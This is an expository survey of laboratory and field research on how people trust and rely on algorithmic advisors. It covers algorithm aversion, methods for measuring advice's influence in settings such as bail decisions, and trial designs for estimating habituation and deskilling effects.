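# Longitudinal field studies of algorithmic advisors: do laboratory findings on trust and reliance hold?

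## What laboratory studies found about trust in algorithmic advice

An algorithmic advisor is a system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges use one when they see a risk score before sentencing, as do clinicians who read a language model's comments on a patient's notes and people who ask a chatbot whether to change jobs. Researchers have studied how people treat such advice for more than two decades, and most of their evidence comes from simulated experiments. These are short studies, usually online, in which the decisions affect nothing beyond the participant's pay.

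People who ignore or follow an algorithm in a 20-minute online task may not do the same over a year at work. A participant in an experiment has a few dollars at stake, answers to nobody and will probably never use the algorithm again, whereas a worker has a manager who can see what she did with the advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents an economic model in which workers forecast an uncertain outcome from their private information and an algorithm's signal. Whether they follow or override the algorithm tells observers something about their ability. Low-skill workers would forecast best by following it, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputation, even if they don't dislike algorithms. The result is theoretical, but an experiment with anonymous volunteers could hardly detect this behavior because they have no reputation to protect.

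### The judge-advisor procedure

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a single design, the judge-advisor procedure. "Judge" here means whoever makes the decision. It runs as follows:

1. The participant studies a problem and records a first estimate.
2. The experimenter shows a piece of advice and says where it came from.
3. The participant records a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Pay often depends on how accurate this final estimate is.

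Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and gives a final estimate of 110, she has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Researchers commonly reset the weight to 0 when a participant moves away from the advice and to 1 when she overshoots it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the difference between them is the denominator.

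People discount advice in general, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice does not prove hostility to algorithms. Someone who receives the estimate of one randomly chosen person should usually average it with her own, which gives a weight of 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews research in which people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. To show that people discount an algorithm in particular, a researcher has to compare it with a human advisor of the same quality.

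### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

The best-known evidence of distrust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. Participants had to choose outright between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, unlike in the judge-advisor procedure. In three of the studies, people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and used eight facts from each application to predict how well real MBA students had done. The task took 20 minutes of an hour-long session. In the other two studies, online workers ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

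The MBA studies had two stages. In the first, some participants made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, some did both, and a control group skipped the stage. In the second, everyone made a single choice about whose forecasts to use for ten more students, and earned a $1 bonus for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth. One of the studies put everyone in the group that did both, and another replaced the participant's own forecasts with a stranger's.

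The model forecast better than people in every study. Human errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters perform, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. If the group that saw both forecasters is limited to participants who saw the model do better, the gap is still significant in three of the four studies but not in the fourth, an airline study (p = 0.11).

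Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the pattern to people tolerating errors less from a model than from a human. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in the model in every study that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. The stakes were small. In the first MBA study, the human's forecasts would have earned $1.38 on average and the model's $1.78, so a participant who turned the model down gave up about 40 cents. Participants also had to make an all-or-nothing choice, whereas in most jobs a person can follow the advice on one case and reject it on the next. That difference may matter a good deal. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects reliance, cites work by Burton and colleagues in which people overcame the aversion when they could modify an algorithm's advice.

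Logg and colleagues found something close to the opposite. They gave every participant the same advice and changed only its label. In one task, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph (he weighed 164 pounds) and then read the advice "163 pounds", labeled as coming from either an algorithm or participants in an earlier study. Both labels were true, since the algorithm averaged those participants' guesses.

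| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict one person's attraction to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction task. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would favor the human advice.

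Two of their other experiments are more relevant to work. In one, participants did the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but with no information about past performance. 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. The other experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants. With only four questions and an iPad raffle as the reward, the experiment is weak evidence about professional behavior, but few laboratory studies include professionals at all.

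The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make mistakes.

It is hard to say what this predicts for a workplace. Workers can rely on their own judgment instead of the algorithm, and they often have professional experience. Both factors lowered reliance in the laboratory. But participants in the 2015 studies learned the true answer seconds after each forecast, while many workers learn it months later or never. Workers who never find out that the algorithm was wrong can't lose trust in it because of that error.

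Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool this kind of evidence. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. People preferred AI by d = 0.27 where both conditions held and leaned toward humans otherwise. *How we really judge AI* (2025), MIT's account of the work, lists fraud detection as a case where people favor AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as cases where they resist it. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how personal the task was. This is a weakness because their ratings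 may differ from what the original participants thought.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 effect sizes on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 people, and finds a mild average aversion (d = −0.21). The aversion has weakened over time and is close to zero in the most recent studies. It is also weaker in experiments that more closely resemble ordinary life (those with higher ecological validity). This last finding is the most direct hint in the laboratory literature that laboratory methods exaggerate aversion.

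The two reviews also contradict each other about robots. Qin, Lu and colleagues find that people appreciate physical robots more than intangible algorithms, while the consumer review finds that people respond most negatively to robots. Averages that depend this much on which studies are included are a poor guide to any particular office or clinic. Both reviews largely concern how people respond to AI compared with a human, a choice workers seldom face once their employer has installed the system.

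### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Some of the apparent disagreement in this literature arises because "trust" can mean several things. In the strict sense, trust is an attitude, the expectation that the advisor will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the effect of the advice on a person's decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, show how easily the two can differ: a person may greatly trust a system simply because it agrees with her, or distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

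Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, which requires following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an advisor gives yes-or-no recommendations on 100 cases and is right in 80. Someone who accepts all of them makes 80 correct decisions without exercising any judgment. Someone who overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations makes 100 correct decisions. Someone who overrides 20 at random will, on average, reject 16 good recommendations and 4 bad ones, and make 68 correct decisions. The override rate is 20% in both of the last two cases, so the rate alone is not enough to judge whether the overrides were correct.

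Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that deals with this by looking only at cases where the person's first decision and the advice disagreed. It measures how often people switched when the advice was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their decision when they were right and the advice was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use it. The measure requires a record of what each person would have decided before seeing the advice. Experimenters can ask for this, and did in 20 of the 22 studies. Workplace records rarely contain it, which makes reliance harder to measure there.

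### Five claims that field studies can test

Five claims recur in the laboratory literature, with unequal support.

1. People abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues found this in two quite different forecasting tasks, though they add that a fair number of participants kept using the model after watching it make mistakes.
2. People often weight an algorithm's advice above a human's. Logg and colleagues found this repeatedly among lay people who had no feedback on accuracy. The weight was still too low: when participants learned that the algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates, they gave it a weight of 0.34, where something close to 1 would have served them best.
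3. People fail to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis and, as Martech Zone, a marketing site, reports it, humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g, a close relative of Cohen's d, was −0.23). People who could reliably spot the bad advice would have done better than either.
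4. Experience and accuracy information improve reliance. The support here is weak. Participants in an online investment game were readier to rely on algorithmic fund managers if they had met one first, but readier does not mean better.
5. Stated trust predicts reliance. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people with more confidence in the model than in the human were more likely to choose the model.

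The larger of the two airline studies shows how the claims about experience and errors can both be partly true, though they seem to conflict. Control participants, who had seen no forecasts, expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly. Those who had watched it perform expected 15 or 16, and the true figure was 6. Experience therefore made people's beliefs about the model more accurate, but it also made them less likely to choose the better forecaster.

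*Knowing About Knowing* cites a study in which participants' appreciation of the algorithm fell as they received more detail about its performance, perhaps because the more elaborate format was tiring to process. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for other ways of helping people judge advice. Techniques that make people think harder about a recommendation, or get a second opinion on it, tended to improve appropriate reliance. Explanations that cite examples or list the features behind a prediction had no clear effect, and neither did displays of the AI's uncertainty. *Knowing About Knowing* also presents overestimating one's own competence as an obstacle to appropriate reliance.

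People's stated trust in an algorithm is related to whether they rely on it, but only loosely. In the 2015 studies, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, only 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, and 55% of those who had.

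*Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) suggests why, using the investment game mentioned above. Each participant played four games of 24 rounds, two with a human fund manager and two with an algorithm, and the researchers matched the funds so that the returns were almost identical. In every round, participants forecast the fund's return, decided whether to invest and then saw the result. Two uncorrelated factors predicted how much they favored the algorithm: how well they expected it to do compared with the human, and how high a return they had to expect before investing with it. Two people who think an advisor is equally accurate can therefore rely on it to different degrees, because one needs a higher expected return before investing. A questionnaire about the advisor's accuracy alone will not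 detect this difference.

### What counts as a longitudinal field study

The studies behind these claims used participants and tasks very different from those in most workplaces. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, so these are probably among the more careful in the field. Even so, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Raees and Papangelis add that how reliance develops over time has received little study, because most studies score each interaction separately.

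An earlier survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, describes the tasks used in these studies. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but they also recommended medicines for aliens and counted jellybeans in a picture. A task like counting jellybeans is useful because anyone can do it and the researcher can control whatever might confound the result. However, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to real applications.

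A longitudinal field study has to meet three criteria. The decisions must be real, with consequences for someone other than the researcher. The advisor must be deployed, meaning that people receive its advice in the normal course of the activity. Researchers must also observe its use repeatedly over weeks, months or years, long enough for habits to form or break.

Few studies combine real stakes, a working system and repeated use. A trial that records one consultation per doctor may involve real patients and a working system, but it can't measure habit. Multi-day advice studies can include repeated use and still lack real stakes. Studies that meet all three conditions are probably rare largely because an employer has to install the system, keep it running and let outsiders examine the decisions, including the bad ones, for as long as the study lasts.

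## How reliance is measured in the field, and how it changes with use

Most workplaces that use an algorithmic advisor record what it recommended and what the worker decided. The easiest figure to calculate from these records is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two match. It is often called adherence or compliance. It is a poor measure of reliance because it also counts cases in which the worker would have made the same decision without the recommendation.

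### Agreement and influence

Adherence, the share of decisions that match a tool's recommendations, doesn't measure the tool's influence, because some decisions would have matched anyway. Suppose two clinicians see a tool's recommendation for every patient, and each makes the recommended decision 85% of the time. If one would have matched it for 80% of patients without seeing it and the other for only half, the tool raised the first clinician's agreement by 5 percentage points and the second's by 35.

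The 5-point change in the agreement rate is also a net figure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call a decision "yielding" if it matches the recommendation only when the person sees it, and "contrarian" if it matches only when she doesn't see it. The change in the agreement rate is the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. A change of 5 points could mean 5% yielding and none contrarian, or 20% yielding and 15% contrarian. In the second case, the tool changed 35% of her yes-or-no decisions.

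A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides real figures. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation: either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. The judge saw this for a randomly selected subset of cases. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

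| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation's net influence was 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. If none of the decisions were contrarian, the judge switched to the recommendation in fewer than one in five of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the judge moved toward harsh recommendations in some cases and lenient ones in others, so comparing only bail rates would have missed the influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions, so showing that advice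 influences decisions does not show that it improves them.

### Finding out what people would have decided alone

One solution is silent running, in which the tool processes each case and stores its recommendation where nobody involved in the decision can see it. Hospitals also call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital evaluation that began by hiding the software's outputs from radiologists and other clinicians.

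Hospitals mostly use silent running to check the tool itself, and *AI as an intervention* recommends this check before an expensive randomized trial. *The silent trial* describes a model built to detect obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

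Running a tool silently gives researchers the 80% in the clinician's example, which is the agreement rate when the advice is hidden. They still need the 85%, the rate when it is shown. If a hospital runs a tool silently for three months and then switches it on, new staff or a winter surge in patients could also change the agreement rate. It is safer to show the advice in some randomly chosen cases and hide it in others over the same period, as in Dane County. A trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya also ran its advisor silently for the clinicians who did not see its advice.

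Another solution is to ask people for a first decision before they see the advice, as in the judge-advisor procedure. Researchers can then see which individual decisions changed, whereas silent running gives them only averages across groups of cases. Knowing the first decision also affects how they classify errors. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a traditional view in which accepting any incorrect recommendation counts as over-reliance, even if a doctor had already made the same wrong diagnosis before seeing the tool's.

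Even laboratory researchers often don't ask participants to decide alone before seeing the system's output. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) classifies 370 effect sizes from experiments on people working with AI. In 236 of them, participants saw the output while they were deciding, and in only 114 did they decide alone first and then have the chance to revise. Asking for a first decision is a greater burden at work, where staff have to decide every case twice. It may also change the behavior researchers want to measure, because someone who has just committed to an answer has probably thought harder about the case and may be reluctant to back down.

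Researchers can avoid both problems when the recommendation depends on whether a score is above or below a cutoff. Suppose a tool scores defendants from 0 to 100 and recommends prison at 50 or more. Defendants who score 49 and 51 should be very similar, but their judges receive opposite recommendations. A jump in the imprisonment rate at 50 is therefore evidence that the recommendation influenced judges. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used it to study sentencing in Virginia and found that nonviolent offenders just below a cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and had sentences about 23% shorter.

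The method uses ordinary court records and doesn't require anyone to withhold advice. However, it measures influence only for cases near the cutoff, where a judge may be least sure what to do. It also compares one recommendation with another, so it can't show what judges would do without a score.

A cutoff comparison can also mislead if something else changes at the same score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, faced this problem with bail decisions in Kentucky, where other relevant factors also changed at the recommendation threshold. Those factors were present before the recommendations began, so Albright compared the jump at the threshold before and after. As an invented example, suppose people just below a cutoff were 10 percentage points more likely than people just above it to receive a lenient decision before the recommendations began, and 25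 points more likely afterward. The estimated effect of the recommendation would be 15 points. This method fails if something else changed when the recommendations began and affected only one side of the cutoff.

### How one decision affects the next

Randomly showing advice in some cases and hiding it in others gives a clean comparison only if the advice in one case has no effect on the same person's decisions in other cases. That is doubtful for anyone who uses a tool every day. A doctor who has seen 200 alerts may react to the next one differently from a doctor who has seen none, and may also make different decisions when there is no alert.

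Raji and Liu (2025) developed this objection in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, using the Dane County trial, in which one judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The judge might have ignored the score to treat all defendants consistently, but might have built it into the routine if it had appeared in every case. The trial would then underestimate the effect of adopting the score for everyone.

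In their model, a judge's responsiveness is the probability that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have disagreed with. In the simplest version it grows with exposure:

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases that came with advice)

The judge's starting responsiveness is *b*, *a* is how strongly exposure affects it, and *ρ* is the gap between how often the tool recommends detention and how often she would order it alone. The advice then raises her detention rate by her responsiveness times *ρ*. Raji and Liu compare two experiments, each with two identical judges. In the first, both judges see advice in half of their cases, so their responsiveness settles at *b* + *a*/2. In the second, one judge always sees advice and the other never does, so the advised judge's responsiveness is *b* + *a*. The second experiment's estimate of the advice's effect is therefore larger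 by *aρ*/2.

If *b* = 0.2, *a* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.2, responsiveness is 0.4 when judges get advice in half of the cases and 0.6 when they get it in all of them. Advice would appear to raise detention by 8 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, even though the judges and the tool are the same.

Exposure can also make people less responsive. A judge may be able to act on only so many high-risk warnings before she starts to discount them. If the advice covers only half of her cases, she sees fewer warnings and discounts them less, so the half-and-half experiment would overestimate the effect of full adoption. Raji and Liu also model a judge who loses trust as she sees the tool make mistakes, as participants did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. This version applies only where people learn the outcomes. Even in the laboratory, only 98 of the 370 effect sizes mentioned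 above came from tasks that gave such feedback.

Raji and Liu reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges who behaved according to these models, to see how much the design could matter. The estimated effect on decisions changed by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but very little for white men. The simulation shows what would happen if judges behaved as the models assume, but it does not test whether they do.

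The original analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), tested whether advice in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected whether the judge was responding to the overall share of cases with advice. It checks whether the results depend on the order in which advised and unadvised cases arrived, and reordering the cases does not change that share. The test therefore does not show how the judge would have behaved with advice in every case.

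Randomized trials of algorithmic assistance rarely assess whether its effect changes with repeated exposure or lingers after the assistance ends. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 such trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 (18.6%) assessed either question, although every trial gave advice to at least one person more than once. About three-quarters of the 274 trials took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each.

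The count of 51 is approximate. The AI research tool Elicit searched for the papers, screened them and did the first data extraction. One person then checked the extracted data and corrected the record of how 36 trials had handled repeated exposure. Screening errors could also have excluded relevant trials before anyone looked at them.

### Four effects of repeated advice

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of having advice on the current case from the effect that earlier advice has had on the person. At any point in a trial, a decision-maker could be in one of four situations. Let Y(a, b) be the average outcome in each, such as the share of correct decisions, where a is 1 if she had advice on every earlier case and 0 if she had none, and b is 1 if she has advice now and 0 if she doesn't.

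| | No advice now | Advice now |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on any earlier case | Y(0,0) | Y(0,1) |
| Advice on every earlier case | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) |

The four effects are differences between these averages:

- global effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)
- immediate effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- habituation effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)
- skilling effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

The global effect is what an employer usually wants to know: how outcomes with advice on every case compare with outcomes if nobody had ever received it. The immediate effect is the change when someone receives advice for the first time, and the habituation effect is the further change from having used it before. Adding these two gives the global effect, because Y(0,1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out:

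[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

A global effect near zero can therefore be the sum of two large effects with opposite signs. If advice raises accuracy by 5 points at first use and habituation later lowers it by 5 points, a trial of long-term use will find no benefit. An employer might then discard a tool that helped until people got used to it.

When the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people do worse at first and then learn to use the tool. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving staff realistic practice before they use it on actual cases, or redesigning the interface to make it easier to learn. When the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, the initial benefit fades. People may have started to accept everything the tool recommends, or they may have grown tired of it and begun to ignore it. These problems need nearly opposite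 remedies but produce the same pattern of effects, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which is occurring.

The change in the global effect since the start of a trial is the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A global effect that changes over time is therefore not proof of habituation, because the immediate effect may have changed. The immediate effect can be larger in December than in January, for instance, because patients are sicker and a first piece of advice helps more.

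The skilling effect compares the performance of people who have just lost algorithmic advice with that of people who never had it. A negative value means deskilling, which doesn't require anyone to get worse in absolute terms. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants took an unassisted test before and after a middle phase in which some could request AI help. Those with no AI improved by 1.95 correct items per minute, and those with cheap access to it improved by 1.32. By Wang and Baiocchi's definition, that would be a negative skilling effect of about 0.63 items per minute. The evidence is weak because the difference passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10) and the task was a short puzzle session.

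The comparison group also has to be randomly assigned. In the same experiment, participants who had chosen to request help went on to solve 3.42 items per minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. People who were struggling may have been more likely to ask, so this gap can't be attributed to the help.

### A worked example of growing automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough scrutiny. Wang and Baiocchi model a version of it that grows with use, and simple invented numbers show how it distorts a trial. Suppose a worker makes yes-or-no decisions with a tool that is right 80% of the time. She is equally likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong. Because there are only two options, she is correct if she agrees with a right recommendation or disagrees with a wrong one:

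accuracy = (tool's accuracy × agreement) + (tool's error rate × disagreement)

She would agree with the tool in 60% of cases without seeing its advice, in 70% when she first uses it, and in 90% after long use. Her accuracy is then:

- without advice: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- at first use: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- after long use: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The immediate effect is 0.06, the habituation effect is 0.12 and the global effect is 0.18. Her accuracy improves because she defers more often to a tool that is more accurate than she is, even though she never learns to recognize a bad recommendation.

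Now suppose researchers toss a coin for each case to decide whether she sees the advice. She sees it half as often as she would if she always had the tool, so the habit grows half as much. Her agreement in advised cases settles at 80% instead of 90%, and her accuracy in those cases is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Assume her unaided accuracy stays at 0.56. The researchers would report an effect of 0.12, when full adoption would produce 0.18. With more workers, their estimate would be more precise but would still settle on 0.12.

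With a tool that is right only 40% of the time, the same habit does harm:

| Situation | Agreement | Accuracy, tool right 80% of the time | Accuracy, tool right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| First use | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Long use, advice in half of cases | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Long use, advice in every case | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Full adoption of the bad tool would lower accuracy by 0.06, but the coin-toss trial would show a loss of only 0.04. In both examples, the trial underestimates the effect by a third. This error is probably more serious with the bad tool, because an employer might accept a small loss in exchange for faster work and then suffer a larger one.

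If people tire of advice, the coin-toss trial overstates the global effect instead. Suppose the worker agrees with the good tool in 90% of cases at first, but in only 70% after long use with advice on every case. If her agreement settles at 80% when she gets advice half the time, the trial again gives 0.12, but the global effect is only 0.06. The same trial result can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how people adapt.

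Wang and Baiocchi also model people who gradually learn when to trust the tool. Suppose the worker starts out as in the first example, but after long use she agrees with the good tool in 90% of cases when it is right and only 50% when it is wrong. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, higher than the 0.74 she reached through automation bias. But she agrees with the tool less often overall, in 82% of cases instead of 90%, so a manager who judged the tool by adherence would prefer the worker with automation bias.

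### The stepped double wedge trial

To estimate all four effects, researchers need people in each of the four situations at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge trial. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, everyone begins without the intervention, and groups start receiving it at different times. The double version adds groups that begin with advice and lose it at different times, along with people who always have it and people who never do. With four cases per person, the schedule has eight groups:

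| Group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | advice | advice | advice | advice |
| Starts at case 2 | – | advice | advice | advice |
| Starts at case 3 | – | – | advice | advice |
| Starts at case 4 | – | – | – | advice |
| Stops at case 2 | advice | – | – | – |
| Stops at case 3 | advice | advice | – | – |
| Stops at case 4 | advice | advice | advice | – |
| Never | – | – | – | – |

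At case 3, people in the "always" and "stops at case 4" groups have had advice every time, while those in the "never" and "starts at case 4" groups have had none. Comparing these two sets gives the global effect. The "starts at case 3" group is receiving advice for the first time. Comparing it with people who have had none gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with people who have had advice every time gives the habituation effect. The "stops at case 3" group has just lost its advice, so comparing it with people who have never had any gives the skilling effect.

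The design extends Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*. They studied interventions whose effects fade with repetition, such as promotional mail that people learn to ignore. They choose group sizes that minimize the worst-case error, and Wang and Baiocchi adapt this approach to add the global and skilling effects.

The double wedge is harder to run than randomizing patients by odd or even record number, because it requires software that tracks each clinician's schedule and her progress through it. A hospital might find it easier to switch advice on and off by month, but the "first use" group would then have up to a month's experience by the time researchers measured its results, so the estimate of the immediate effect would include some habituation.

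The method also depends on several assumptions. The algorithm must stay fixed throughout the trial, because otherwise a change in the tool could look like a change in the people using it. Advice must affect outcomes only through the decision. People must not act differently because they expect a switch, an assumption that could easily fail if doctors know they will lose the tool next week and start practicing without it. Colleagues must also not influence one another's decisions, which is hard to guarantee in a shared office or ward. If they do, researchers may have to assign whole sites to each schedule, and they would need many more people.

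Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models fit this framework poorly. The framework assumes that an unchanging tool recommends a single decision, whereas a language model produces free text that depends on what the user asks, and it may adapt to her preferences over time. The four effects are still meaningful for a chatbot, but an estimate of habituation would combine changes in the user with changes in the advice.

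The double wedge's largest practical drawback is the sample size it needs. People start and stop receiving advice at different times, which leaves fewer of them for any single comparison, and differences in their initial skill add noise. A coin-toss trial largely avoids the noise from skill differences because each person handles both advised and unadvised cases. With few participants, its biased estimate of the global effect can therefore be closer to the truth on average than the double wedge's unbiased but noisier estimate.

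Wang and Baiocchi simulated how many decision-makers the double wedge would need to estimate the global effect more accurately than the coin toss. When automation bias grew, that number depended on how much full exposure raised the probability of agreeing with the tool. The double wedge needed about 175 decision-makers for a rise of 20 percentage points, as in the worked example, about 833 for 10 points and about 3,678 for 5 points. These thresholds depend on the simulation's other settings, but even the smallest is about twice the median of 89 decision-makers in the trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed.

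An employer with fewer staff could randomly give some workers advice on every case and others none. This design estimates the global effect more efficiently than the double wedge and avoids the bias of the coin-toss design. Repeating the comparison over several months would show whether the benefit was growing or shrinking. But it could not separate habituation from other workplace changes, or show how the advised workers performed after the tool was removed.

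## Studies between the laboratory and the field

A workplace differs from a simulated experiment in so many ways that it is hard to tell which one explains a difference in results. Some researchers have therefore changed just one part of the experiment. They repeat the task over several days, give the advice in a conversation instead of as a number on a screen, or change what participants stand to gain or lose. None of these studies meets all three criteria for a longitudinal field study, but they help to show which findings might hold outside the laboratory.

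### Advice over days and weeks

In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022) ran two studies in which 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days, following the judge-advisor procedure. The studies used ecological momentary assessment, which prompts people to answer short questions during their ordinary lives, usually by phone. The researchers tested how the source of the advice (human or algorithm), its accuracy and the passage of time together affected how much people used the advice.

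Throughout the period, participants used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. Most of this penalty built up early, along a logarithmic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. On an exact logarithmic curve, the penalty grows as much between days 1 and 2 as between days 4 and 8, and half of its growth over 18 days is complete soon after day 4. Researchers who stopped after two days would see only the steepest part and could mistake it for a continuing decline.

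The result concerns bad advice, which people are often right to ignore. Suppose the true value is 100, a participant first estimates 110, and the advice is 150. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.4, her final estimate is 126, but with a weight of 0.2 it is 118, which is closer to the truth. Poor advice can still help when it errs in the opposite direction from her estimate. The participants did apply a double standard, since humans who performed equally badly kept more influence. But they may have erred by being too lenient with the humans, and the result doesn't show that people abandon an algorithm that forecasts well.

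*Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (Chacon, Reyes and Kausel, 2025) reports two studies in which 427 engineers and non-engineers predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers used the inaccurate algorithm less and less as the days passed, and their trend differed significantly from that of non-engineers. The studies could not randomly assign people to a profession, so the difference could be due to engineers' training or to something else about people who choose engineering. Either way, the average response of the general public may not reliably predict how one profession will respond.

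### One error among good advice

An algorithm that employers keep using probably gives good advice most of the time and sometimes makes a bad mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, simulated this with 87 online participants, who played the manager of a flood protection organization. In each of ten rounds, they forecast a river's water level, saw an advisor's forecast, revised their own and then learned the true level. One group was told the advisor was an algorithm and the other that it was an expert, but both saw the same numbers. The advisor's first forecast was badly wrong, and the other nine were good.

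Leffrang and colleagues expected participants to turn against the algorithm immediately after the bad forecast, but the results did not confirm this. Use of the algorithm's advice then grew more over time than use of the expert's. Across all rounds, the average weight of advice was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert. The display showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants had some reason to treat the bad forecast as an exception. The sample was small, and following the bad forecast cost only about 60 pence in lost bonus.

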